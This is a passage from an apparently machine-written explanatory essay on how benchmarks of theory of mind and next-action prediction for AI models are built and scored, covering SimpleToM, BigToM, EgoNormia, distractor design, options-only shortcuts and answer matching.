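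A model can score at chance level without guessing. If it is reliably right about half of the stories and reliably wrong about the rest, it scores 50%. GPT-4o's 49.5% on next actions is an average over ten types of story, and Gu and colleagues found that models did well on some types, such as stories about health products, and much worse on many others.

The test procedure affects how far below chance a model falls, though. Gu and colleagues had models reply with a letter, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Llama-3.1-8B was below chance on next actions both ways, at 38.5% and 28.9%. Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba, scored 25.3% in the original study and 50.7% in the follow-up, and its score on judgement rose from 23.4% to 74.0%. A gap that size is far too large to be luck, so at least for Qwen, a single score reflects the prompt and scoring method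 as much as the model.

### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues propose two explanations for the gap. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it under ordinary conditions. In the second case, the right kind of help should get the model to apply what it knows.

They tried several ways to help the model. Gu and colleagues had introduced the reminder, which puts the mental-state question and the model's own answer into the prompt before the next-action question. In Mary's case, the prompt includes the answer that she is probably unaware of the mould. Another method shows the model one solved next-action question from the same family of stories. Test-time training instead uses that solved question to make three small adjustments to a set of added weights, then resets them after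 the model answers the new question.

| Model | Question | No help | Reminder | Reminder and training | Solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Next action | 28.9% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Judgement | 26.2% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Next action | 50.7% | 62.0% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Judgement | 74.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | Next action | 69.6% | 74.8% | 77.3% | 73.4% |
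| GPT-oss-20B | Judgement | 3.1% | 17.6% | 18.7% | 26.8% |

For Llama, the reminder accounts for most of the improvement in next actions. Training without the reminder raised the score only to 37.1%. The reminder doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement is good evidence that Llama could already get from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary pays" in many stories where it had picked the wrong action. Llama might still not use that ability in a simulation, where it would get the reminder only if the designers built it in.

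The judgement scores fit this explanation less well. If the solved example had taught Llama to account for the character's ignorance, its judgement score should have risen too, because that ignorance makes paying both likely and reasonable. Instead, Llama's score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, and Qwen's fell from 74.0% to 45.4%. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved on judgement with every kind of help but remained well below chance.

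The solved examples may have simply taught the models to pick the ordinary action. In SimpleToM, the right next action is always an ordinary one, such as paying or offering to help, and one example may be enough to suggest the pattern. The models probably gained little from copying answers to closely related stories, since Llama and Qwen scored only two to three points lower overall when the examples came from other families of stories. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate better reasoning from learning which kind of answer tends to be right.

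Some failures persist even when the model receives the correct mental states. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a test of how characters' beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. They gave each model a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene. Qwen still scored only 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%; chance is about 14%. The models seem to have had trouble reasoning about the changes, but another prompt might have helped more, so failing with a few kinds of help doesn't prove that they lack the ability.

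A model can also answer wrongly even when it contains the right information. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes two models whose internal activity carried information about different characters' beliefs. Each model still scored quite differently depending on whether a character's belief was true or false.

Chung and colleagues looked more closely at what a reminder contributes by testing Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text, on 200 next-action questions from SimpleToM. Jev scored 65.0% without help, 80.5% when the prompt included the question about the character's awareness without an answer, and 88.5% when it also included Jev's own answer. But a fixed answer of "No" for every story produced exactly the same picks as Jev's own answers. Even with the opposite of its own answer, which presumably meant stating in most cases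 that the character did know, Jev scored 75.5%.

So most of Jev's improvement came from mentioning awareness. This supports the idea of an unused ability, at least for Jev, but it is not evidence that the model benefits from working out what each character knows.

### The same answer every time

"No" is the right answer to every mental-state question in SimpleToM, because the character never knows the hidden fact. A model that always answers "No" would therefore score 100% on mental states, so Llama's 99.4% is weaker evidence that it recognises beliefs than it seems. A model could also score 100% on next actions by ignoring the first sentence of each story and picking the ordinary action. Llama's 28.9% on next actions is harder to explain by such shortcuts, because ignoring the hidden fact would not lead a model to choose the action that fits it.

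Gu and colleagues deliberately chose false beliefs because when a character's belief is true, a model can predict the action from the facts alone, so a right answer doesn't show that it considered the belief. That is a good reason to include false beliefs, but a test with only false beliefs rewards a model for always assuming the character is ignorant. Asking about the same scene twice, once with the belief true and once with it false, fixes this.

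BigToM, the benchmark by Gandhi and colleagues, has one answer option for each state of knowledge. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The next-action question offers one action that fits oat milk in the pitcher and another that fits almond milk. Both versions have the same two options, but the almond-milk action is correct in the true-belief version and the oat-milk action is correct in the false-belief version.

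Gandhi and colleagues use paired scoring, which gives credit for the false-belief version only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. Otherwise, a model that missed the swap would get credit for predicting that Noor acts as if she had oat milk. Suppose a test has 100 stories in two versions each, which makes 200 questions. Some simple rules would score as follows.

| Model's rule | True belief | False belief | Single questions | Pairs |
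|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action that fits the original milk | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the action that fits the swapped milk | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses what Noor saw | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always gives the same answer gets 100 of the 200 questions right but none of the pairs. Scoring the questions separately can't distinguish it from a model that guesses, but paired scoring can, because the guesser gets both versions right by luck in a quarter of the stories. SimpleToM has only the false-belief version of each story, so a model that always answers as if nothing has changed gets every question right.

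The average of the single scores doesn't determine the paired score. If a model is right on a share *a* of the true-belief versions and a share *b* of the false-belief versions, its paired score lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

The paired score is lowest when the model's errors in the two versions fall on different stories. Without an example or a sentence stating the character's initial belief, GPT-4 chose the right next action 98% of the time with true beliefs and 81% with false ones. Its paired score was 79%, the minimum possible with those accuracies. It therefore got at least one version of every story right, and in about 21% of the stories it gave the same answer whether or not the character had seen the change. In nearly all of these, it picked the action that fits the changed situation.

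The difference is larger when the model has to infer a belief from an action. With the initial belief stated, GPT-4 scored 62% and 77% on the two versions, an average of about 70%, but got both right in only 40% of stories. In 59%, it gave the same answer to both versions, so one was right. Those stories supplied about two fifths of its correct answers, even though GPT-4 didn't distinguish between the versions.

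Paired scoring still can't show how a model distinguishes the two versions. BigToM's stories state whether the character notices the change, and Gu and colleagues point out that a model can succeed by matching such words. This may partly explain why GPT-4 scored 81% or 92% on BigToM's false-belief actions, depending on whether the story stated the initial belief, while a later version of GPT-4 scored only 63.0% on SimpleToM's next actions. The reminder, which puts the character's awareness into the prompt, raised that score to 90.1%.

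Combining the two designs would close both loopholes. SimpleToM's stories could keep their plain wording and gain a second version in which the character learns the fact, for example because a shop assistant has just opened the can in front of Mary. The correct answer in that version would be that she reports the mould, and a model would have to change its answer between the versions to earn any credit.

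## Actions written for altered versions of a filmed scene

The two actions in a SimpleToM question differ because of one hidden fact, but Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) changed much more of the situation in *EgoNormia*. They took short first-person videos of everyday life and asked what the person wearing the camera should do next. For the wrong answers, they had a language model write three altered versions of each scene and used the actions that would suit those versions. The dataset has 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos.

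The question is what the wearer should do, so the answer marked correct is the action that people judge most appropriate, which may differ from what the wearer did. The annotators chose an action before seeing the rest of the scene and couldn't change their choice afterwards.

### Four ways to walk a dog

The videos come from Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of footage from wearable cameras. For each clip, a model first writes a description of about 200 words, covering the activity, the people and the place. GPT-4o then writes the most appropriate action for that scene. It also turns the description into three new ones and writes an action for each that would be right there but out of place in the original. The prompt for this step includes an example about a dog:

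| Version of the scene | Action written for it |
|---|---|
| Original: a pet owner walks a dog beside a road on a sunny day | Lead the dog along the pavement on a leash |
| A dog trainer is with a stray | Call the dog with a treat and lead it to a shelter |
| Someone wants to keep a tiny dog clean in a muddy field | Carry the dog across the field |
| A blind person walks through a crowded city with a guide dog | Let the dog lead by its harness |

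Rezaei and colleagues then add "none" as a fifth option.

All four actions are sensible ways to handle a dog, so knowing about dogs isn't enough to pick one. Choosing the harness suggests that the model thought the wearer was blind, but this is weaker evidence than in SimpleToM because the versions differ in several facts at once. The prompt asks GPT-4o to change the wearer's intention and role, move the activity to an earlier or later step, and, in the last version, reverse the wearer's role. A model that picks the shelter might have mistaken the pet for a stray, or the owner for a trainer.

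A model can reject some options just by checking which objects are in the scene. The prompt forbids actions that give away their context, but its own example mentions a muddy field, which anyone who sees dry pavement can rule out without considering what is appropriate. Rezaei and colleagues told the models they tested not to rule out options only by checking what is present in the scene. On the annotation form, they gave annotators nearly the opposite instruction, that an action mentioning something absent should not count as best.

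The altered versions exist only as text. There is no film of the blind person and the guide dog, for example, so nobody can check whether a model would switch to the harness in that scene. Models therefore cannot be scored on the original and altered scenes as a pair.

### What the filters and annotators removed

Rezaei and colleagues started with 4,446 samples. They used language models to remove actions that would be infeasible or harmful in any situation. They also removed questions whose answer was obvious without the video. Two annotators then had to agree on the best action, and they could write their own if no listed action was right. When they did, the researchers either worked the new action into the question or rejected the question.

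The annotators' step halved the number of questions, and 85% of the remainder passed a final expert check. These two steps alone would leave 42.5% of the questions, and 41.7% of the original samples survived the whole process, so the automatic filters seem to have removed very little.

Rezaei and colleagues report 3,095 annotations from 90 people, all in the United States, but two annotations for each of the final questions would total 3,706. Some questions may have had only one annotator, or the reported count may be incomplete.

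### Scores with and without the video

After choosing an action, the model chooses one of five justifications for it. The main score counts a question as right only if both choices are right. Rezaei and colleagues ran the test in three ways: without any view of the scene, with a written description of it, and with frames from the video. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Model | No video | Written description | Video |
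|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | – | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.8% | – | 53.9% |

People scored 92.4%. Always choosing the same position in the list scores up to 25.3%, above the 20% chance level for a single five-option question, presumably because "none" is rarely the correct answer. This baseline is the same for actions, for justifications and for both together, so the right action and the right justification must be at the same position. Otherwise, a fixed choice would get both right less often than either one.

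Without the video, the models did about as well as the fixed choice or worse, so they could get little from the options alone. Most improved a great deal when given the video. The benefit seems to come more from recognising the scene than from following events, at least for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which picked the right action 51.9% of the time with the frames in order and 50.2% with them shuffled. Shuffling lowered the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by about five points.

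The scores in the table come from the July 2025 version of *EgoNormia*. In a June version, Rezaei and colleagues reported a best score of 53.7%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47.2% in that version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 36.0% in June to 25.5% in July. The number of questions and the human score stayed the same, so the changes probably come from how the authors ran the models. I wouldn't read much into gaps of a few points between models. In an even earlier version, the best score was 45%.

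Rezaei and colleagues kept questions on which people agreed, which raises the score that other people can expect. The effect is clearest in a subset of 200 questions on which five annotators agreed, where the human score is 100% and the best model's is 64.7%. No whole number of right answers out of 200 gives 64.7%, so the calculation must have left some questions out (123 right out of 190 would fit). People got both parts right on only 8 of 11 difficult questions that Rezaei and colleagues wrote by hand about footage from a robot assistant.

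Showing GPT-4o answer keys from other questions also helped, even when those questions came from random scenes. On the questions held back for this experiment, it picked the right action 44.9% of the time without answer keys, 51.0% with five from random scenes, and 54.5% with five from similar scenes. So nearly two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on finding a similar scene. GPT-4o may have learned from the random examples what kind of action tends to be right in this test.

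Newer results are scarce. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, on 543 of the questions. It picked the right action 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set. The real improvement may be smaller, because GPT-4o scored 56.7% on those 543 questions and 45.1% on the full set. We can't tell from these scores how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

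### More than one sensible action

In one of the videos, a hiking companion has a boot stuck in the mud. The camera wearer could step in and help pull, keep a distance and offer encouragement, or find another route. The answer marked correct is to move to dry ground and let the companion hold on while pulling free. That is a good choice, but a friend who stepped straight into the mud to help would not be behaving badly.

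Rezaei and colleagues allow for this with a separate task in which the model marks every sensible action, whether or not it is the best. If P is the set that people marked and M the set that the model marked, the score is

|P ∩ M| / |P ∪ M|

The score is the number of actions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If people marked helping from dry ground and stepping into the mud, and the model marked helping from dry ground and giving encouragement, they share one action out of three, so the score is 1/3.

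Giving the same answer to every question scores at most 40.5% on this task. If the best such answer is to mark all four written actions as sensible, the average question has about 1.6 sensible actions (0.405 × 4), and between a fifth and three fifths of the questions have more than one. On those questions, a model can choose an action the annotators called sensible and still get no credit on the main task.

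The models also rank differently on the two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at picking the single best action, but it scored only 46.4% at marking sensible actions, compared with 59.6% for GPT-4o and 85.1% for people. GPT-4o scored 55.9% on this task without the video, so the task depends much less on the scene than the main one does.

Rezaei and colleagues also sorted the errors on 100 questions by type. Misjudging which norm should take priority, for instance helping over staying safe, accounted for a larger share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than of GPT-4o's, and an even larger share of people's. As models improve, more of their remaining "errors" may therefore be disagreements about which of two acceptable actions is better.

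Later work on similar clips supports the worry about a single answer key. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed the list of options and had annotators write down the reasonable next actions, which came to an average of 3.34 per clip. When two people independently annotated the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on the set of reasonable actions but only 0.61 on which one to choose.

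Li and colleagues also dispute some of the original answer keys. In one clip, the wearer is partway through mowing a strip of lawn. The answer key is to rake up the clippings, but their annotators would carry on mowing. They found that people often disagreed with the original keys, particularly because the keys gave too little weight to safety and coordination. This is compatible with a human score of 92.4%, because people can agree on the best of four listed actions even when they would have done something else.

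### Changing only the fifth option

Jung and colleagues used 543 questions, all from scenes in which someone other than the camera wearer is doing something. They kept the video, the answer key and the three distractors the same and changed only the fifth option. This option was the original "none", an action from another video chosen at random, or an action that someone else in the same scene was performing. In one example, someone in view is working on a handrail, and the added option is to grind one of its joints.

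| Fifth option | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: picked the fifth | Gemini 3 Flash: right | Gemini 3 Flash: picked the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 56.7% | 11.0% | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| Action from a random video | 57.5% | 10.1% | 62.6% | 9.8% |
| Another person's action in the scene | 42.4% | 35.0% | 32.4% | 51.6% |

The models picked a random action, like the bicycle in the kitchen question, about 10% of the time, and including it made little difference to accuracy. GPT-4o picked the other person's action 35.0% of the time, and Gemini picked it 51.6% of the time. Gemini's accuracy fell by more than half, even though the scene, the right answer and the 20% chance level hadn't changed. With 543 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so luck can't explain drops of 14 and 34 points.

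The new option also reversed the order of the models. Gemini led GPT-4o by about 10 points when the fifth option was "none" and trailed by 10 when it was the other person's action. Someone choosing between the two for a simulation would reach opposite conclusions depending on that one option.

The models' preferences among the original four actions hardly changed, however. When Gemini picked one of those four, it was right 69% of the time with "none" as the fifth option (66.9 out of 97.4), 69% with the random action and 67% with the other person's action. For GPT-4o, the figures were 64%, 64% and 65%. So the new option reduced picks of right and wrong answers by about the same proportion. Gemini still distinguished the answer key from the three original distractors about as well as before, and its 66.9% had measured only that ability.

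The original distractors are actions that would fit altered versions of the filmed scene, so they seldom include what other people in the video are doing. A simulated agent usually sees other agents acting, so a high score on the original list doesn't show that it would choose its own action instead of copying one it sees.

The comparison with random actions shows that adding another concrete action isn't enough to cause the drop. It doesn't fully establish why the models chose the other person's action, because an action from a random video usually doesn't fit the scene. A better control would be an action that suits the scene but that nobody is performing. Copying can also be right, since if someone is lifting one end of a sofa, lifting the other end may be the best thing to do. Jung and colleagues accept that following another person isn't always clearly wrong. GPT-5.4 selected the questions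 automatically, so some of the new "distractors" could be acceptable answers.

Jung and colleagues designed their main benchmark to avoid this problem. Its photographs show other people performing actions that only one person can perform, such as batting in a baseball game. The right answer is something a person at the camera's position could do, such as umpiring. In the four-option questions, two of the wrong answers are other people's actions, so a model picking at random would choose one of them half the time. GPT-4o chose one in 73.0% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash in 58.9%, which suggests that acceptable copying doesn't explain all of the earlier result. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, chose one in only 21.5%, and the one person who took the test did so in 3.9%.

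## Finding the answer from the options alone

In many tests, a model can find the answer key without seeing the scenario. Researchers check for this with an options-only test, which hides the scenario and counts how often a model still picks the answer key. A score well above chance means that something about the options sets the answer key apart. When Rezaei and colleagues hid the EgoNormia videos, the models scored little or no better than a program that always picks the same position in the list, which is a good sign.

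Suppose the kitchen question had these options:

- A. Leo hands over the milk.
- B. Leo tells Dana that the milk smelled sour an hour ago and that she may want to open a new carton.
- C. Leo sings.
- D. Leo locks his bicycle.

Someone who knew nothing about the kitchen would still guess B, because it is the longest and most careful option, and C and D are unrelated to A and B. If the author also tended to put the right answer second, a model that tends to pick B would score even higher.

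People leave such clues without meaning to. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced the film-still test Visual Commonsense Reasoning, gives earlier examples. When people wrote right and wrong endings for short stories, the right ones tended to be longer. On one story test, a model could score 75% using only features such as word choice and punctuation. In another dataset, people had to contradict sentences such as "A skateboarder is doing tricks". They often wrote "Nobody is doing tricks", so the word "nobody" became a strong hint that a sentence was a contradiction.

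### Positions and labels

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Its effect on the score depends on where the correct answers are. A model that can solve half of the questions and picks A for the rest scores 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70% if A is correct for 40% of the rest. If the correct answers to those questions are spread evenly over the four positions, it scores 62.5%, the same as a model that guesses at random on them scores on average.

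Test authors usually control for a model's preference for one position, such as A, by shuffling the options of each question. Shuffling stops the preference from raising or lowering the average score, but the model still has it. To detect it, a researcher can ask each four-option question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once in every position. A model that always picks A is right exactly once in four. A stricter rule gives credit only if the model is right all four times. Random guessing achieves this on about 0.4% of questions.

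The typography of the list can affect results even when the options are rotated. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used rotation to control for order and varied only the typography. They tested seven models on five sets of image questions. They presented each list in 48 formats, combining four kinds of label (such as A, a, 1 and I), four kinds of punctuation around the label and three ways of separating the options. The ranking of the models often changed with the format. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second from last in one format and first in another, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points between the two.

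Part of the cause is how a model's software splits text into tokens. Some models receive "(A" as a single token, so the bare letter they must answer with never appears in the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 lost 43 points on average in formats where this happened. Gemma 3 always receives the letter separately, and its accuracy varied least.

The effect is smaller in newer models, at least in the two that Rosenthal and colleagues report in detail. On one dataset, GPT-5.2-nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4% depending on the format, and GPT-5.2-mini between 67.6% and 71.8%. The larger model scored higher in all 48 formats. Typography could therefore hide or reverse a gap of two or three points between such models, but not a gap of ten.

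### Making right answers serve as wrong ones

Shuffling and careful formatting don't help when the right answer is better written than the distractors. For Visual Commonsense Reasoning, crowd workers looked at stills from 110,000 film scenes and wrote about 290,000 questions, each with a right answer. An algorithm called adversarial matching then supplied all the distractors by reusing each right answer in exactly three other questions.

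Four questions are enough to show why this helps:

| Situation | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Dana asks Leo for milk that he knows is sour | Warns her about the milk |
| Priya reaches the stop as her bus pulls away | Looks up the next bus |
| Sam's neighbour has locked herself out, and Sam has her spare key | Fetches the key |
| Mia's phone rings in the cinema | Turns it off |

Each question needs three distractors, so it gets the correct answers to the other three questions, and all four lists contain the same options. "Fetches the key" is right for Sam and wrong for Leo, Priya and Mia. A model that sees only the options and rates this one highest picks it all four times and is right once, for a score of 25%. It gets the same score if it rates any other option highest, including the longest or most careful one, because that option is the same in every list.

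With more questions the lists differ, and the 25% is no longer guaranteed. Suppose four questions have vivid answers and four have dull ones, and the algorithm gives each vivid answer three dull distractors and each dull answer three vivid ones. Every answer is still right once and wrong three times. Yet a model that always picks a vivid option gets the four questions with vivid answers right and scores 50%. Balancing the answers makes each one uninformative on its own, but comparing the options in a list can still help a model find the right one.

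An options-only test is therefore still necessary, and Visual Commonsense Reasoning does well on it. BERT, a 2018 language model, scored 27.6% after training on the options alone, where chance is 25%. With 26,534 questions, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the excess is real but very small. *From Recognition to Cognition* compares this with four older video tests whose wrong answers were written by people. BERT scored between 33.8% and 45.8% on those tests from the options alone, where chance is 20% because each question has five options.

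### Choosing which answers to borrow

Borrowing answers at random would give Leo options such as "Looks up the next bus", which are easy to reject. A good distractor has to fit the question without being another way of stating the right answer. Adversarial matching gives each possible pairing a weight:

W(i, j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

Here q_i is a question, r_i its right answer and r_j the right answer to another question. P_rel is one language model's estimate of the probability that r_j is a valid answer to q_i. P_sim is another model's estimate of the probability that r_i and r_j mean the same thing or that one implies the other. The first term rewards relevance to the question, the second penalises similarity to the right answer, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

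With some invented probabilities for the kitchen question, the weights come out as follows.

| Candidate | P_rel | P_sim | Weight with λ = 0.1 | Weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo says that the milk has gone off | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.40 | −3.10 |
| Leo hands Dana the carton | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.52 | −0.56 |
| Leo locks his bicycle | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.62 |

The bicycle is irrelevant, so it doesn't get the highest weight at either value of λ. With λ = 1, the carton does, as it should. With λ = 0.1, the highest weight goes to a paraphrase of the answer key, which would then be marked wrong. The carton would overtake it only if the similarity model gave a probability above about 98% that the paraphrase and the key mean the same. So a low λ makes the questions harder, partly by making some of them unfair.

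The developers set λ by having people answer 100 questions at each of several values. They chose 0.1 for the answers, the value at which people were right about 90% of the time. In each round, the algorithm assigns every answer to exactly one question, using the assignment with the highest total weight. If it gave each question its highest-weighted candidates instead, a popular answer would appear in many questions. In later rounds, it also compares candidates with the distractors already in the list, so that the distractors differ from each other.

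### What borrowing leaves open

A borrowed answer can mention people or things that don't belong in the scene. The algorithm replaces the people with people from the new still, which sometimes produces nonsense such as "person1 is kissing person1". It also groups answers by their pronouns before matching them, because otherwise a model could reject an option just because it contains "she" in a scene with only men. A household simulation would need the same treatment for names, rooms and objects.

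Even with these repairs, the right answer is the only option written for its question. In the four-question example, anyone who reads that Dana has asked for milk will choose the option that mentions milk, whether or not they know the milk is sour. This shortcut requires the question as well as the options, so a test that shows only the options will miss it. On Visual Commonsense Reasoning, BERT's score without the image rose from 27.6% to 53.8% when the question was added to the options. The best model that used the image scored 63.8% on the same questions, so most of its advantage over guessing was available without the image.

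An answer borrowed as a distractor can also be right. In one still, the question is what a woman would do if she caught two others whispering. The answer key is that she would switch their seats, since she seems to be a teacher. One distractor is that she would look concerned and ask what was funny, which teachers also do. The model introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* gave the answer key 45% and this distractor 39%. The formula can't distinguish a second right answer like this from an excellent distractor. The two actions don't mean the same, so the similarity penalty is small, and the distractor's relevance counts in its favour.

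### Borrowed actions for tutors and smart glasses

Two later tests borrow their distractors in ways that suit actions better. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) consists of short dialogues between a tutor and a student who refuses to work, withdraws or becomes upset. Language models wrote the dialogues from published case studies of real students. The model taking the test picks what the tutor should do. The answer key is something that worked for this student, and the three distractors are things that worked for other students. Each candidate receives a score:

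similarity of setting × (1 − similarity of behaviour) × (1 − similarity of intervention)

The last factor compares the candidate with everything known to have worked for this student. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum much like the one in adversarial matching, with an extra term for the student's behaviour. That term favours actions that would be right in a similar classroom if the student had a different problem. These distractors come close to the carton of milk, and picking one suggests that the model misread the student.

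A language model then selects three of the ten best candidates and rewrites all four options, including the answer key, in the same vocabulary, length and tone. If it rewrote only the distractors, the answer key might stand out as the one option in a different style.

Eleven models scored between 49.2% and 63.0%, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. The models scored between 85.8% and 93.1% on a two-option version the developers also made, in which the distractor is something that failed for the same student. Having fewer options explains only part of the difference, since the highest scores after correction for guessing are 0.51 with four options and 0.86 with two.

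It isn't clear how many of the errors on the four-option version are real mistakes. All 11 models missed the same 17.5% of the questions, and on 40.3% of those they all picked the same distractor. Models choosing independently and at random among the three distractors would all agree on about one in 59,000 questions. Similar training could have led the models to the same mistake, but they would also agree if the distractor were the better idea. The developers explicitly don't claim that the other options would be ineffective, and something that helped another student might have helped this one too. The score therefore measures agreement with what worked in the case study, which is narrower than good tutoring.

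The other test shows how much the choice of distractors matters when everything else stays the same. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, recorded 348 people acting out everyday situations while wearing camera glasses. A model has to work out what the wearer would want a digital assistant to do, such as search for whether an item can be recycled. The distractors are the goals of other recordings, and every recording has two sets of them. For the goal of searching how to train a dog to sit, the sets might be:

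- Similar: search how to take care of a tree, search for uplifting videos such as dog videos, search how to memorise information.
- Dissimilar: check whether Henry Cavill starred in *Man of Steel*, play a guided meditation, add chicken to the grocery list.

The similar distractors fall between the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity to the right goal, and the dissimilar ones fall below the 80th. Leaving out the top 1% presumably avoids goals nearly identical to the right one.

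| | Dissimilar distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 93% |
| Best model | 91% | 84% |

These scores are from a subset of recordings that people could judge from sight and sound. The similar distractors raised the best model's error rate from 9% to 16% and people's from 3% to 7%.

Dissimilar sets may also bring back an options-only shortcut. About two thirds of all the goals are searches, but the dissimilar list for the dog contains only two searches, including the correct answer. If that list is typical, a model that always picks a search would be right about half the time.

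Veerabadran and colleagues also show examples in which a borrowed goal is right. In one, someone is drawing a vase. The keyed answer is to search for images of vases and flowers, but the people who took the test all chose another option, searching for drawing tutorials. They scored 0%, while three quarters of the models chose the keyed answer.

### Training a model on the options

Most options-only tests show a model the options and ask it to guess. Chandak and colleagues made the test harder for a benchmark to pass by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. They then tested it the same way on other items from the same benchmark. The last column corrects its scores for guessing, so that results can be compared across tests with different numbers of options.

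| Test | Chance level | Options-only score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |

GoldenSwag is the closest of these to a next-action test, because the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a short text, often about an everyday activity. Models could score up to 70% on an older test, HellaSwag, without seeing the question, so GoldenSwag includes only HellaSwag questions on which this worked less well. The trained model still scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The filtering had removed clues that an untrained model could use but left others in place.

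Adding distractors didn't stop models from finding the answer from the options alone either. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, compared with four in MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional ones. Chance level fell from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly. Since the added options are all wrong, a classifier that learns to tell them from the human-written ones can rule them out.

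These scores show how well a model could do from the options alone, but not whether models answer this way when they take the test. An ordinary model hasn't trained on the answer keys, and Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options before training. A model that sees the question may also not need shortcuts. But if a trained model can reach 93% from the options, a score of 90% on the full test isn't evidence that a model understood the scenes. By comparison, the 27.6% for Visual Commonsense Reasoning is a good result, since BERT had also trained on the options, although a newer model might score higher.

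### Answer matching

Hiding the options is the surest way to prevent these shortcuts. In answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes a free response. A second model then receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response and the reference mean the same thing. This is easier than a model judge's usual task, which is to decide whether a response is right without a reference answer.

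Chandak and colleagues first tried this on mathematics problems, where a program can establish whether a free response is correct. They measured how well each method of marking agreed with the program, using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two markers would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers as correct. If each marks half of the answers as correct, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 80% gives π = 0.6.

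| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, small model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Model judge without a reference, large model (671 billion) | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. The third method put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often differed on which questions the model could answer, so similar averages don't show that two methods agree on individual questions.

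People had to grade responses to questions with answers in ordinary language. Using web searches and calculators, they graded 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models that compared responses with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Models that judged responses without a reference answer did worse, and the strongest of them usually erred by accepting a wrong answer.

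The format also changed which models looked best. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their answers, while some open models, such as a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, moved down. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models. Rosenthal and colleagues found similar ranking changes with images. They compared the rankings from the two formats using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and only 0.09 on a third.

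In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the formats by asking the same 1,080 questions with four options and without, about recordings that last from ten minutes to more than two hours. They had already discarded questions that a model could guess from the question and options alone. GPT-5.4 still scored 40.9% without the recordings, so, as with GoldenSwag, one model could guess some of the questions that had passed another model's filter.

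Model judges gave free responses partial credit according to a list of criteria, so those scores aren't on the same scale as the multiple-choice scores, but the rankings can still be compared. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus ranked first with options, at 74.6%, and second without them, at 50.8%. Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth with options, at 66.3%, but first without them, at 54.6%.

The clearest loss was on questions about when something happens in a recording. Without options, the five proprietary models lost about half of their accuracy on these. Huang and colleagues explain that a model can confirm a time it sees in the list even if it couldn't have found that time itself. Similarly, an agent that would never have thought of warning Dana may recognise the warning as sensible when a next-action question lists it as option B.

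### Facts have one answer, actions have several

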